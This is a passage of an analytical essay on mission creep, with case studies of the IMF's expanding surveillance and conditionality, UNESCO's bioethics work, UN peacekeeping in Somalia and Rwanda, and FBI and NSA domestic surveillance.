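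These newer conditions, called structural conditions, require changes to institutions, such as selling a state firm or rewriting a banking law. They spread during the 1980s, when the Fund helped manage the Latin American debt crisis and set up a Structural Adjustment Facility for poor countries. In a 1996 declaration, the Fund's ministerial committee included trade liberalization, good governance and sound banking among the aims it recommended to every member.

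*IMF Conditionality and Development Policy Space* (2016), by Alexander Kentikelenis, Thomas Stubbs and Lawrence King, gives the fullest count of the Fund's loan conditions. It lists 55,465 conditions in agreements with 131 countries between 1985 and 2014, an average of more than 400 per country. The number was rising again after 2008, while the Fund was presenting itself as less intrusive. The count treats a minor reporting duty and the sale of a national airline as equal, and it cannot show why anybody added either of them, but it does make it hard to argue that structural lending was a passing phase.

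The Fund's work on banks is the clearest example of failure leading to a new task. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the Fund did not regularly assess the soundness of members' financial sectors before the 1990s. Crises in Sweden, Mexico and East Asia then exposed the gap, and outside evaluators told the Fund in 1999 that it needed more financial expertise. That year it launched a voluntary programme of financial-sector assessments with the World Bank, and in 2001 it created a department for capital markets. In 2007 the Board gave financial-sector policy the same standing as exchange-rate, monetary and fiscal policy. After the global financial crisis, it made regular assessments compulsory for countries whose financial sectors could endanger others.

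Weak banks had caused the crises, and the Fund would have done its original job badly if it had kept ignoring them, so it would be unfair to call this empire-building. Critics said that the Fund had applied a standard remedy to countries it did not fit, and the Fund later admitted that it had made matters worse. Its response still fits the cultural account, because it could have decided to give less advice but instead concluded that it should know about more things.

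### The macro-critical test

The Fund calls its routine monitoring of members' economies surveillance. In 2012 the Board adopted an Integrated Surveillance Decision, which requires staff to cover exchange-rate, monetary, fiscal and financial-sector policy in every country. Surveillance also covers other policies if they can significantly influence a country's "present or prospective" balance of payments or domestic stability. Fund staff call such policies macro-critical. The term came from lending, where it had described structural reforms that a programme needed to meet its macroeconomic objectives.

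Almost any subject can pass this test, because it sets no minimum effect and no time limit. A problem that takes 0.1 percentage points off a country's growth each year leaves it about 0.3 percent poorer after three years than it would have been, which a busy economist could reasonably ignore. After thirty years the loss is about 3 percent, which looks serious. Liu's *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* quotes officials at the Australian Treasury who saw this difficulty: "The challenge is knowing when to stop".

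IMF surveillance had generally looked one to five years ahead, but a 2021 review made economic sustainability a guiding principle, and staff guidance issued in 2022 allowed for longer horizons. As the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF comprehensive surveillance review* (2025) explains, the change recognized that inequality, gender and climate change can have macroeconomic consequences. The Fund's climate strategy, quoted by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, described managing the transition to a low-carbon economy as a macro-critical challenge for "almost every IMF member". For adaptation to climate damage, it identified a narrower group of 60 vulnerable countries.

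The Fund had seen the danger. In the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Enhancing Clarity of Principles for Engagement*, a chapter of the 2024 evaluation, the evaluators recall a staff review of 2014 which warned that this single filter "could imply a massive expansion" of advice, some of it beyond the Fund's expertise. The Fund therefore added a second filter. Staff would analyse a macro-critical subject in any case, but would normally give policy advice only where the Fund had expertise. The later strategies then loosened both filters in different ways:

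| Strategy | Must staff cover macro-critical issues? | What if the Fund lacks expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (2018) | Yes | Give advice anyway |
| Social spending (2019) | Yes | Give general advice only |
| Climate (2021) | Partly voluntary | Give advice anyway |
| Gender (2022) | Partly voluntary | Give general advice only |

In 2021 the Fund adopted a strategy for digital money because it expected the subject to become macro-critical, although it did not yet consider it so. A subject could therefore enter the Fund's work before it had passed the test of being macro-critical.

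Many staff were unsure what the test meant. In the evaluators' survey, 31 percent did not agree that colleagues shared an understanding of how to apply it, and longer-serving staff were less likely to agree. Staff asked for a clearer definition, but many also wanted to keep their discretion. Most of those interviewed said they had been working on economic sustainability since long before the 2021 review. Here the rule seems to have formalized what economists were already doing, as a cultural explanation would predict.

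### Who decided, and what the members thought

The 2024 evaluation, which covers 2012 to 2023, judged the Fund's newer work consistent with its legal framework. The founders had left the Articles of Agreement flexible because they could not foresee the postwar economy, and the legal mandate has not changed since an amendment of 1978. The evaluation also found broad agreement among members that the newer subjects mattered, though not on how far the Fund should go into them. The IMF is a case of mission creep in that it does things few people in 1944 would have expected, but it is a much weaker example of an agency defying its principals.

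The evaluators were more critical of how the decisions were made. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the Managing Director, who heads the staff, had started all five initiatives. The Board had plenty of chances to object, since it held 28 formal and informal meetings on them, but most Executive Directors thought that the Managing Director and a few powerful members had largely determined the outcome. Many also said it was difficult to change course once a process had begun. In addition, management presented its policy agenda to the Board so often that it had an incentive to raise new subjects just to avoid repeating itself.

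The Fund added subjects much more easily than it dropped them. By 2024 it had never decided that one of the newer areas was no longer macro-critical. Because the budget was flat, staff had to fit the extra work around their existing duties, and the Board sometimes endorsed and published a strategy before finding that it was unwilling to pay for it. The Directors agreed that the process needed improving, according to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), but they left most of the hard choices to the next review of surveillance.

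The Fund's official strategy papers may also overstate how far its scope had grown in practice. The Bretton Woods Project, a civil society group that monitors the Fund and the World Bank, reported on a later evaluation in *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026). The evaluators found that staff did not consistently apply the 2021 proposals on sustainability, including those on gender, climate and inequality.

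### American criticism and a partial retreat

The United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, began to object while its government still supported international cooperation on climate. In a September 2023 speech quoted by Liu, Jay Shambaugh, a senior Treasury official in the Biden administration, said that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues". The criticism became harsher under Donald Trump. Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Fund and the World Bank to step back from "their sprawling and unfocused agendas". The American statement to the Development Committee (2025), a ministerial body of the two institutions, added that loan conditions under the Resilience and Sustainability Trust had strayed into non-core areas. The Fund started lending through the trust in 2022 to help countries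 reduce long-term economic risks from climate change and pandemics.

The Fund made some concessions. By October 2025, Bessent was welcoming the news that it was merging its climate and gender units into a single unit for macro-financial and structural policies, according to The Dallas Express. The US Treasury repeated the charge of mission creep in April 2026, but said that the Fund's new surveillance review was taking steps to correct it. In October 2026, Bessent said the Fund was "making progress at getting back to basics", according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). But he thought the change "must go further", and named the resilience lending as lower-value work.

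That lending had not stopped. In September 2026 the Board completed the first review of Liberia's loan under the scheme (IMF, 2026). The other members had not turned against climate work either. When the Board discussed an evaluation of it in May 2026, a few Directors suggested that climate work had crowded out core tasks, but most wanted "sustained institutional support" to preserve the progress made, according to the IMF's summary. Two years after the 2024 evaluation, the Fund had lost separate units and was somewhat less enthusiastic, but it was still lending and most Directors still supported this. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, had doubted that other shareholders would accept even a purely rhetorical cutback.

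### Staying relevant and pleasing shareholders

The cultural explanation has two serious rivals. One is that the Fund takes on new subjects to avoid becoming irrelevant, which was a real danger in the 2000s. In January 2004, members owed it more than 47.5 billion special drawing rights, its unit of account. Argentina, Brazil and Turkey then repaid their loans, hardly anyone took out large new ones, and nearly 500 staff left in the year from May 2008.

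If fear of irrelevance were the main cause, the Fund should have taken on new work when borrowers were scarce. The 2007 decision on financial-sector policy did come during this slump, but it also followed a decade of banking crises and pressure on the Fund to watch exchange rates more closely as trade imbalances widened. The other dates fit less well. Structural conditions spread in the 1980s, when the debt crisis already kept the Fund busy. The strategies on governance, climate and gender came after its resources had quadrupled to about $1 trillion by 2013, and the climate strategy appeared during a pandemic in which the Fund approved 128 commitments worth $160 billion. The Fund may still have worried about losing attention while it was lending heavily, but that version of the hypothesis is much harder to test.

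The other rival explanation is pressure from large shareholders. Liu argues, partly from a study of job postings, that officials adopt the subjects their organization's most powerful member cares about to keep its attention and resources. The timing of the climate work gives this some support. According to the timeline of the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the Managing Director made a statement in November 2015 on the Fund's role in climate change. The Board approved a climate strategy only in 2021, the year a more sympathetic American administration took office. The retreat since 2025 also fits this explanation. So does an account from one of Liu's interviewees, who said that Fund leaders wanted to work on vaccines and met American resistance.

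The shareholder account does not explain everything either. Shambaugh's criticism came from an administration that wanted action on climate, which suggests that the Fund had gone further than its largest member wished. The social spending strategy dates from 2019, during the first Trump administration. Powerful members rarely seem to have ordered the Fund to enter a new field. Liu's interviewees mostly traced such moves to senior officials who tried to anticipate what those members would want.

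Culture and shareholder power probably explain different parts of the Fund's growth. The economists' way of reasoning made it easy to connect almost any subject to the Fund's job. Managing Directors chose which subjects to take up, and the large shareholders affected which choices survived. The cultural explanation is strongest for loan conditions and banking, where economists' own theories suggested which variable to consider next. It is weaker for gender and climate, which professional training alone would not have led most macroeconomists to address. The Fund's leadership initiated that work, the Fund had to hire specialists it was slow to find, and some Executive Directors complained that it was giving detailed advice without enough expertise.

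### UNESCO and borrowed expertise

UNESCO, the United Nations organization for education, science and culture, is an even harder case for the theory that organizations expand from what their staff know. In the 1990s it became the first international organization to set worldwide standards in bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. Under the theory, it should have been among the last to try, because it had no relevant expertise. The subject was also closer to the mandates of other bodies.

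UNESCO's officials got around the problem by recruiting outsiders. In 1993 UNESCO set up an International Bioethics Committee of independent experts, who helped draft the declaration on the human genome that member states adopted in 1997. A broader declaration on bioethics and human rights followed in 2005. The experts gave UNESCO the ability to do the work and the credibility to be taken seriously. They also kept a potentially explosive subject looking technical, which prevented an open political fight. The officials also had some luck, because member states were not deadlocked over the issue, and a deadlock would probably have stopped them.

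Barnett and Finnemore were right that expert authority makes expansion easier, and UNESCO's declarations would have had little influence without it. But officials sought that expertise after the decision to expand, because they wanted to enter the field. Their initiative explains this case better than any professional outlook they shared. The case also suggests that a lack of relevant knowledge does little to prevent mission creep, as long as an organization is free to bring that knowledge in from outside.

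## United Nations peacekeeping in Somalia and Rwanda

The IMF took decades to expand its work from payments deficits to climate policy, but the United Nations went from monitoring a ceasefire in Somalia to hunting a militia leader there in fourteen months. Less than a year later, when the genocide in Rwanda began, UN peacekeepers there had orders not to fire until fired upon.

Peacekeeping developed during the Cold War as a way to separate armies that had agreed to stop fighting. The UN Charter does not mention it, so its rules grew out of practice. Peacekeepers deploy with the consent of the main parties, treat them impartially, and use as little force as possible, traditionally only in self-defence. The Security Council, a body of fifteen member states, writes each mandate. The Secretary-General and his staff, known as the Secretariat, run the mission with troops that governments lend and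 can call home. Chapter VII of the Charter also allows the Council to authorize force without the parties' consent, usually called peace enforcement.

### Somalia, from observers to enforcement

Rebels drove out Somalia's ruler in January 1991, the state collapsed, and drought turned the civil war into a famine. Ali Mahdi and General Mohammed Farah Aideed, the two rival leaders in the capital, Mogadishu, signed letters in March 1992 accepting ceasefire monitors and relief deliveries, according to the United Nations. On 24 April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 751, which set up the UN Operation in Somalia (UNOSOM). *The Effort to Save Somalia* (Poole 2005), an official history of the American military's role, puts UNOSOM's initial strength at fifty observers.

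Observers could not stop armed gangs from stealing the food. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali announced in August that 500 Pakistani guards would go to Somalia, and then asked for 750 soldiers in each of four zones. The Council agreed on 28 August in Resolution 775. According to the United Nations' summary, the mission now also had to protect convoys and distribution centres throughout the country.

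Most of the 3,500 authorized troops never arrived. The Pakistanis landed in September, were outgunned, and stayed at the airfield because Aideed would not let them guard the port or the convoys. In early November the Secretary-General's military adviser, Maurice Baril, told an American admiral that UN troops would still enter only with the parties' consent. The UN kept to this norm, and perhaps a fifth of the relief supplies reached the people who needed them.

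The next enlargement began in Washington. The State Department had wanted American ground troops in Somalia since August. Officers on the Joint Staff, who plan for the US military chiefs, had warned against "a long-term commitment of resources in a no-win situation". On 25 November, as television showed mass starvation, President George H. W. Bush chose the largest of three options. Six days earlier, Boutros-Ghali had told American officials that their military help would not be useful, but he now told the Council that he saw no alternative. On 3 December, in Resolution 794, the Council authorized "all necessary means" to secure relief deliveries. By 20 January 1993, the American-led Unified Task Force, or UNITAF, had 24,500 American troops and about 13,000 from other countries.

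The Secretariat and the American commanders disagreed at once about what a secure environment required, and the commanders refused to go along with the Secretariat's attempts to expand the mandate. Boutros-Ghali and two of his senior peacekeeping officials, Marrack Goulding and Kofi Annan, wanted UNITAF to disarm the factions across the whole country. Goulding and Annan also pressed for troops in the north, where the Americans saw no humanitarian need. General Joseph Hoar, the American commander for the region, had already persuaded his superiors to delete an instruction to disarm forces that interfered with relief. His troops confiscated only heavy weapons, and only in the areas where they worked.

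The Pentagon also had a financial reason for restraint. UNITAF cost $692.2 million, none of which the UN would repay, and the armed services initially had to pay for it out of their operating budgets. Poole recounts that the Defense Department therefore badly wanted a quick handover. This reluctance is compatible with Niskanen's theory, since the work used up money meant for other things. But officers on the Joint Staff also had objections unrelated to money: the United States had no vital interests in Somalia, nobody had defined clear objectives, and the commitment could become open-ended. The experience of Vietnam, where military involvement had deepened while the political goals stayed vague, shaped their thinking.

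Resolution 814, which the Council passed on 26 March 1993, gave the Secretariat much of what it had asked for. A second UN mission, UNOSOM II, would replace UNITAF. It would have Chapter VII powers, a duty to extend security throughout Somalia, and a large part in disarming the factions and rebuilding the state. *Time to Pull Out of Somalia*, a 1993 Heritage Foundation critique, quotes the State Department official David Shinn describing the aim as "basically re-creating a country". American agencies had drafted the resolution. When UNOSOM II took over on 4 May, its headquarters had 22 percent of its authorized staff. A month later the mission had about 18,000 troops, half as many as UNITAF, for a much bigger job.

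On 5 June, Pakistani troops inspected five sites where Aideed's militia was allowed to store weapons. His men ambushed a convoy on its way back and killed twenty-four of the Pakistanis. Pakistan's representative on the Security Council demanded a prompt response, and American officials spent the next day working on the text of a resolution. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was consulted on the wording but did not see the final version. That evening the Council passed Resolution 837, which authorized "all necessary measures" against those responsible, including their arrest and trial, and nobody involved seems to have realized that they were taking a side in a civil war.

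### Who went ahead of the Council

At Powell's request, the drafters of Resolution 837 left out Aideed's name. But Jonathan Howe, a retired American admiral who headed UNOSOM II for the Secretary-General, declared Aideed an outlaw on 17 June after consulting Annan and Boutros-Ghali. He later offered $25,000 for information leading to Aideed's capture. The resolution allowed arrests, and a UN jurist had found grounds to arrest Aideed. Howe was therefore within his mandate, but he had turned a general authority to pursue the attackers into a campaign against one man.

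The mission then used its powers more aggressively. On 12 July American forces supporting the UN destroyed one of Aideed's command centres and killed elders of his clan. They had given warnings before earlier attacks but gave none this time, and many of the other national contingents learned of the plan only afterwards. The attack brought Aideed new supporters.

Howe had been asking for American special forces since 8 June, and he telephoned senior officials in Washington almost daily to press for them. Hoar opposed the idea and put the chance of catching Aideed at one in four. Powell also opposed it until August, when a mine killed four American soldiers and another wounded four more. He then told the defense secretary that without action "we are going to be nibbled to death", and 440 troops, known as Task Force Ranger, arrived on 25 August. Powell had tried for nine months to keep the mission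 small, but he enlarged it to protect soldiers who were already there.

By late September officials in Washington were moving towards a political settlement, but in such small steps that commanders in Mogadishu received no new orders and kept hunting Aideed. On 25 September Aideed's men shot down an American helicopter and killed three soldiers, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. On 3 October Task Force Ranger seized twenty-four of Aideed's followers in a raid, lost two helicopters, and had to fight through the night to get out. Eighteen Americans died and eighty-four were wounded. Two Malaysian soldiers died in the rescue, and the Somalis reported 312 dead.

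President Bill Clinton announced four days later that nearly all American troops would leave by 31 March 1994. In November the Council in effect ended the hunt by setting up a commission to investigate the June ambush. The Council ruled out coercive disarmament the following February, and the last UN troops left in March 1995. In *Nation-Building*, the law professor Sean Murphy divides the intervention into four phases and calls the last one the UN's retraction from nation-building.

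The Council therefore voted for every major enlargement of the mission, usually at the urging of either the Secretary-General or the United States. Officials in the field went further than the Council mainly by choosing the most ambitious reading of what it had already allowed. Their choices mattered a great deal, since Resolution 837 did not require anyone to offer a reward for Aideed's capture or send commandos after him. But even if Howe had been more cautious, UNOSOM II would still have had orders to disarm the factions and help build a state, and it would probably have come into conflict with Aideed.

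### How "mission creep" got its name

The phrase "mission creep" reached print in April 1993, in a Washington Post column by Jim Hoagland, while UNITAF was still in charge. The earliest quotation in Word Spy's dictionary entry for *mission creep* is also from that year. It describes American troops who had "unofficially widened" their role to include rebuilding houses, digging wells and creating police forces. At first, then, people used the term for soldiers taking on extra tasks that nobody had authorized. Creating police forces was a partial exception, because officials in Washington had approved the idea in principle in December.

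In September, Robert Gosende, the senior American diplomat in Mogadishu, proposed that Task Force Ranger pursue Aideed's lieutenants as well as Aideed himself, and that troops sweep the worst parts of the city. Hoar warned Powell that American forces would have to stay indefinitely, with a "potential for additional mission creep", unless the UN changed its strategy or ran the operation far better. At about the same time, the Rangers began concentrating on six of the lieutenants, and the October raid was part of that effort.

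Poole adds sceptically that whether a step counted as mission creep depended on how officials defined the mission at the time. The hunt for Aideed went far beyond the ceasefire mandate of April 1992, but it was the task set by Resolution 837.

The term "mission creep" remained in use after the operation ended. In September 1994, with American troops in Haiti, Defense Secretary William Perry promised that "we will continue to resist mission creep" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). By 2000, journalists were applying the term to Vice President Al Gore's use of helicopters.

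### Rwanda and the January cable

Rwanda's government and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front signed a peace agreement in August 1993. They asked for an international force with wide duties, including tracking down arms caches and recovering weapons from civilians. The Secretary-General proposed a smaller role that kept some help with recovering arms, but the Council removed that as well. On 5 October 1993, two days after the Mogadishu raid, the Council adopted Resolution 872. It told the new mission, UNAMIR, to contribute to security in the capital, Kigali, within a weapons-secure area that the parties themselves would establish.

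The United Nations' 1999 independent inquiry uses the cables to reconstruct what followed. In November 1993 UNAMIR's commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, sent headquarters draft rules of engagement that would have allowed force to stop crimes against humanity. He never got a formal reply. On 11 January 1994 he reported that an informant, a senior trainer in the Interahamwe militia, had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali. The informant suspected the purpose was to exterminate them, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. He offered to show the peacekeepers a cache of at least 135 weapons.

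Dallaire wrote that he intended to act within 36 hours. He admitted that the offer might be a trap, but asked for guidance only on how to protect the informant. Annan, who by now headed the peacekeeping department, replied in cables that his deputy Iqbal Riza signed. In the first, headquarters told UNAMIR to take no action until it had clear guidance. Dallaire's civilian superior then reported that Rwanda's prime minister designate had total confidence in the informant, and asked how to proceed. In the second cable, headquarters refused permission for the raid because it thought the raid clearly exceeded Resolution 872. Headquarters wanted above all to avoid "the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". It instructed the mission to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and to assume that he knew nothing about it.

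This followed from the norm of consent, since Habyarimana's government was among those that had invited the peacekeepers. It was also disastrous, because his party controlled the militia. The party's president reportedly ordered his people to hand out weapons faster after Dallaire and his civilian superior confronted him.

Dallaire kept asking to act against arms caches. In February he proposed operations with the support of the Rwandan police and army, which lacked the resources to run such searches themselves. Headquarters insisted that UNAMIR could only support the police, and Annan reminded him that the parties, not the UN, had to establish the weapons-secure area. Belgium's foreign minister wrote to the Secretary-General in favour of a stronger mandate, but the inquiry found no sign that anyone seriously considered it. On 6 April Habyarimana's plane was shot down, and the killing began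 within hours. The next morning Dallaire warned Riza that he might need force to save the prime minister. Riza confirmed that UNAMIR was not to fire until fired upon, and Rwandan soldiers found and shot her soon afterwards. They also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its contingent, and on 21 April the Council cut the mission to 270 people. About 800,000 people died in roughly a hundred days.

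### How much the rules explain

Headquarters had good textual grounds for its refusal. The Council had considered giving the mission a role in recovering weapons but removed it from the mandate, so a raid on a cache looked like exactly what it had declined to authorize. Michael Barnett, who worked at the US mission to the UN in 1994, argues in *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002) that many Secretariat officials thought restraint was right as well as convenient. They believed that peacekeepers belonged where there was a peace to keep, and that another failure like Somalia might leave the UN unable to help anyone. Their training also led them to interpret preparations for mass murder as a collapsing ceasefire.

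The United Nations inquiry put more weight on the lack of resources and political will, which its chairman, Ingvar Carlsson, called the "overriding failure" (*Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team*, 1999). UNAMIR was slow to form and short of troops and equipment, and Dallaire said it could not have mounted an operation to rescue the Belgians. A broader mandate might have changed little without a larger force. But the inquiry also found serious mistakes in how the UN used the resources it had, and in January Dallaire thought he had enough troops to seize one arms cache.

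Some of the same people worked on both missions. In December 1992, Annan had pressed the Americans to disarm as many Somalis as possible. Thirteen months later, his department would not let a UN commander in Rwanda seize 135 rifles. Asking a large American army to take the risk of disarming people is different from taking it with a weak UN force, but the norms of peacekeeping had not changed, and Somalia had shown what could happen when peacekeepers went to inspect a militia's weapons. Fear of repeating that experience probably determined how strictly officials read the rules.

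Purely cultural explanations do not predict whether peacekeepers will use too much force or too little. Barnett and Finnemore cite observers who thought that peacekeepers were too aggressive in civil conflicts because they brought the equipment and outlook of wars between states. They also describe Yasushi Akashi, a UN envoy who had succeeded in Cambodia by staying neutral and avoiding force. He took the same approach in Bosnia, and critics blamed him for failing to defend the civilians in its safe areas. Both accounts are plausible, but they trace opposite errors to the same attachment to routine. To predict which error to expect, one has to know which rule the staff thought applied and what had happened the last time they used it.

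### Protecting civilians, on paper and in practice

The Council itself changed the norms before the Rwanda inquiry had reported. In October 1999 it authorized peacekeepers in Sierra Leone to protect civilians under imminent threat of physical violence, where the mission was deployed and within its capabilities. Similar language became standard in the mandates of large missions. In March 2013 the Council went further in the Democratic Republic of Congo, creating an intervention brigade of about 3,000 troops, mostly from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, with orders to "neutralize" armed groups. In the resolution, the Council described the brigade as exceptional and said that it set no precedent, but it kept renewing the brigade for more than a decade.

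Mandates also became longer. Resolution 872 had given UNAMIR about eight tasks. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres complained to the Council that its mission in South Sudan had 209, and compared such mandates to Christmas trees. As head of the agency, he was asking his principals to give him less to do. The South Sudan count divides the work into much smaller tasks, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

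The scope of peacekeeping grew far less in practice than in the Council's mandates. In 2014 the UN's internal auditors examined 507 attacks on civilians from the previous four years and found that missions had responded immediately to only a fifth. Missions almost never used force, even when they had the authority. Commanders often consulted their own governments before obeying a risky order, and those governments rarely wanted to risk casualties.

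This history can be read as evidence that norms contain a mission until its principals rewrite them, or that norms fail to contain it. The first reading fits more of the record: the Pakistanis who stayed at the airfield in 1992, the refusal of Dallaire's raid, and the Council's votes in 1999 and 2013. The best evidence for the second comes from the summer of 1993, when Howe, under pressure and with a vaguely worded resolution, drew the UN into a war with one faction without asking the Council again. The first reading also makes the norms sound more protective than they were. The Secretariat lobbied for broader powers in Somalia and got them within months. In Rwanda, containing the mission meant leaving people to die whom it might have saved.

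### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The governments that enlarged these mandates have since cut their funding. In October 2025 UN officials said they would send home about a quarter of all peacekeeping troops and police, or 13,000 to 14,000 people, because they could not pay for them. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that the General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion in July 2026, 10 percent less than the year before. It mainly argues that smaller budgets do not solve a $4.2 billion payment problem, because the UN cannot spend contributions that have not arrived.

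Adebajo (2026), in *UN peacekeeping in crisis*, blames the Trump administration for preventing the UN from doing its peacekeeping work, and notes that the world has more armed conflicts than at any time since 1946. The funding cuts therefore did not come from a lack of demand. Jakkie Cilliers of the Institute for Security Studies points out in allAfrica's *Peacekeeping Funding Cuts Mean Africa Must Rethink Security* (2026) that there is no shortage of soldiers either, at least in Africa.

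Guterres presented a review of all UN peace operations to the General Assembly on 26 August 2026. Member states had requested it two years earlier, hoping for more flexible missions, according to the United Nations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*. allAfrica's *UN Peace Operations Work to Create, Preserve Peace* (2026) reports that he told the Assembly that governments increasingly send missions to contain violence rather than to implement peace agreements. Containing violence is very different from the work for which the norms of consent and minimum force developed.

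A mission that loses a quarter of its troops to budget cuts may still have the same mandate. In Lebanon, where peacekeepers have served since 1978, the Security Council has gone further and decided to end the mission. In August 2025, under American pressure, it extended the mandate for the last time, to 31 December 2026, and gave the peacekeepers a year after that to leave.

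## The FBI, the NSA and the legal limits on surveillance

The resolutions that enlarged the Somalia mission were public, but intelligence agencies do most of their work in secret, so the legislators and judges who are supposed to limit them may not know how far a task has spread. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, both expanded under these conditions. The FBI officials who ran domestic intelligence seldom asked whether it was legal, while the NSA came to employ a large staff to make sure that it obeyed its rules.

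### How the FBI came to investigate "subversives"

A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church examined the FBI's files in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) states that Congress had never set clear legal standards for the Bureau's domestic intelligence work. Attorney General Charles Bonaparte created the Bureau by order in 1908, and Congress then funded it each year. When congressmen asked about safeguards, he assured them that the Attorney General would always know, or ought to know, what the agents were doing. In 1916 Congress added a clause to the Justice Department's budget that let the Attorney General order investigations into official matters controlled by his department or the State Department.

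During the First World War, the Bureau investigated pacifists and labour organizers as well as German agents, and after the war it turned to anarchists and communists. In 1919 its director, William Flynn, told agents to concentrate on foreigners, because the only federal law available was a deportation statute, but also to investigate citizens in case the evidence proved useful in later prosecutions. Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone ended this in 1924 by confining the Bureau to investigating violations of federal law. Its new director, J. Edgar Hoover, largely kept to that limit for twelve years.

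In August 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Hoover for a general picture of fascist and communist activity in the United States. By Hoover's account, he replied that no agency was collecting such information, but that the FBI could do so under the 1916 budget clause if the State Department asked. The Secretary of State then asked. Two years later Hoover recommended expanding the work in great secrecy and advised against seeking a new law because the debate would attract attention, and Roosevelt agreed.

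Much of the FBI's further expansion was possible because the word "subversive" had no legal definition. In September 1939 Roosevelt publicly put the FBI in charge of investigating espionage, sabotage and breaches of the neutrality laws. He used the phrase "subversive activities" only when asking local police to pass on information, but the Bureau later cited his statement as authority to investigate subversion in general. The Communist Party was a reasonable place to start, given its ties to a foreign government that ran spies in the United States. But the Bureau also investigated other organizations to find out whether communists were trying to influence them. It watched the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights group, for more than 25 years, although an early report had found that the group tended to avoid communist activities.

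By the time the Church Committee investigated, the targets included the women's liberation movement, conservative Christian groups, and church and university groups opposed to the Vietnam War. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the committee's report, lists more than 480,000 headquarters files on "subversion". Between 1955 and 1975 the FBI carried out 740,000 investigations of subversive matters and 190,000 of "extremist" ones, or about 127 new cases a day, though many were probably brief. Government auditors estimated that only 1.3 percent of the investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction, and that about 2 percent gave any warning of what the person was going to do.

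### The covert programmes of 1956 to 1971

In 1956 the Bureau moved from collecting information to trying to disrupt the groups it was watching. It called these operations COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls the name a misnomer for covert action against Americans. Headquarters approved 2,370 actions, most of them minor, such as mailing hostile articles to newspapers. Others were cruel or dangerous. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and stirred up conflict between groups with a history of violence.

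Five programmes targeted the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups, black nationalist groups and the New Left. These labels did little to limit the work. The Bureau counted Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was committed to nonviolence, as a black nationalist "hate group". The supervisor of the New Left programme told the committee that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever strictly defined the term "New Left".

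Presidents and attorneys general plainly asked for surveillance, but the disruption was mostly the Bureau's own idea. They ordered inquiries into subversive activities during successive crises, and the Church Committee (1976) found substantial support from the public and all branches of government for some of the central aims, including action against Klan violence in the early 1960s. Lyndon Johnson's White House also asked the Bureau for information on his critics. Hoover told senior officials something about the disruption operations against the Communist Party and the Klan, but apparently nothing about those against black nationalists and the New Left. The committee's staff explained that the FBI assumed it had a general mandate and so frequently did not tell its superiors about specific policies.

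William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence division for ten years, testified that he had never heard anybody there, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful or ethical. COINTELPRO began partly because Supreme Court decisions had made communists harder to prosecute, so the FBI looked for ways to act against them outside the courts.

Budget maximization is a poor explanation for the FBI's mission creep. Hoover wanted to keep the Bureau out of narcotics enforcement, so he wasn't trying to take on every possible task, and secret operations were unlikely to impress the congressmen who set his budget. A shared belief that the FBI was defending the country against an internal enemy is a better explanation, though presidents helped sustain that belief.

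Burglars exposed some of the files in March 1971, and Hoover ended the programmes the next month. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that tied domestic security investigations to possible crimes, and the Bureau's caseload fell from over 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to show a special court probable cause that each target of domestic wiretapping for foreign intelligence was a foreign power or its agent.

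### How nearly every phone call became relevant

The NSA had its own scandal in the 1970s. Schlanger writes in *Infiltrate the NSA* that for decades it had collected most international telegrams leaving the United States. The agency accepted the new legal limits and mostly kept to them until the attacks of 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush then authorized it to collect communications data in bulk without going to the FISA court, because his administration thought the court's procedures were too slow. The programme included records of the numbers, times and durations of Americans' phone calls, but not what was said.

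In 2006 the government moved the phone records onto a statutory footing. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records. In March of that year Congress had amended the section to require reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorized investigation, and its supporters presented the change as a restriction. Two months later a FISA judge accepted the following argument:

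1. The FBI always has open investigations into particular terrorist groups.
2. Unknown members of those groups may be in phone contact with known ones.
3. Analysts can find such contacts only by searching a large collection of records, and nobody can tell beforehand which records will matter.
4. The whole collection is therefore relevant to the investigations.

Each step sounds fairly reasonable, but together they make almost any record "relevant". In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, rejected the argument by three votes to two. In a passage that Techdirt (2014) reproduced, the Board objected that the argument was little different from declaring the records "relevant to counterterrorism in general". The Board also pointed out that the statute allowed the FBI to obtain records, but the phone companies sent them straight to the NSA.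 It added that the statute did not provide for daily deliveries of records that did not yet exist when the court issued its order.

But at least fifteen judges had signed the orders, which came up for renewal about every 90 days. The two dissenting members of the Board thought the judges' agreement, and the Justice Department's, deserved considerable weight. Congress had also renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, after the executive branch offered members a classified description of the programme. Many members never saw the description, and in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House.

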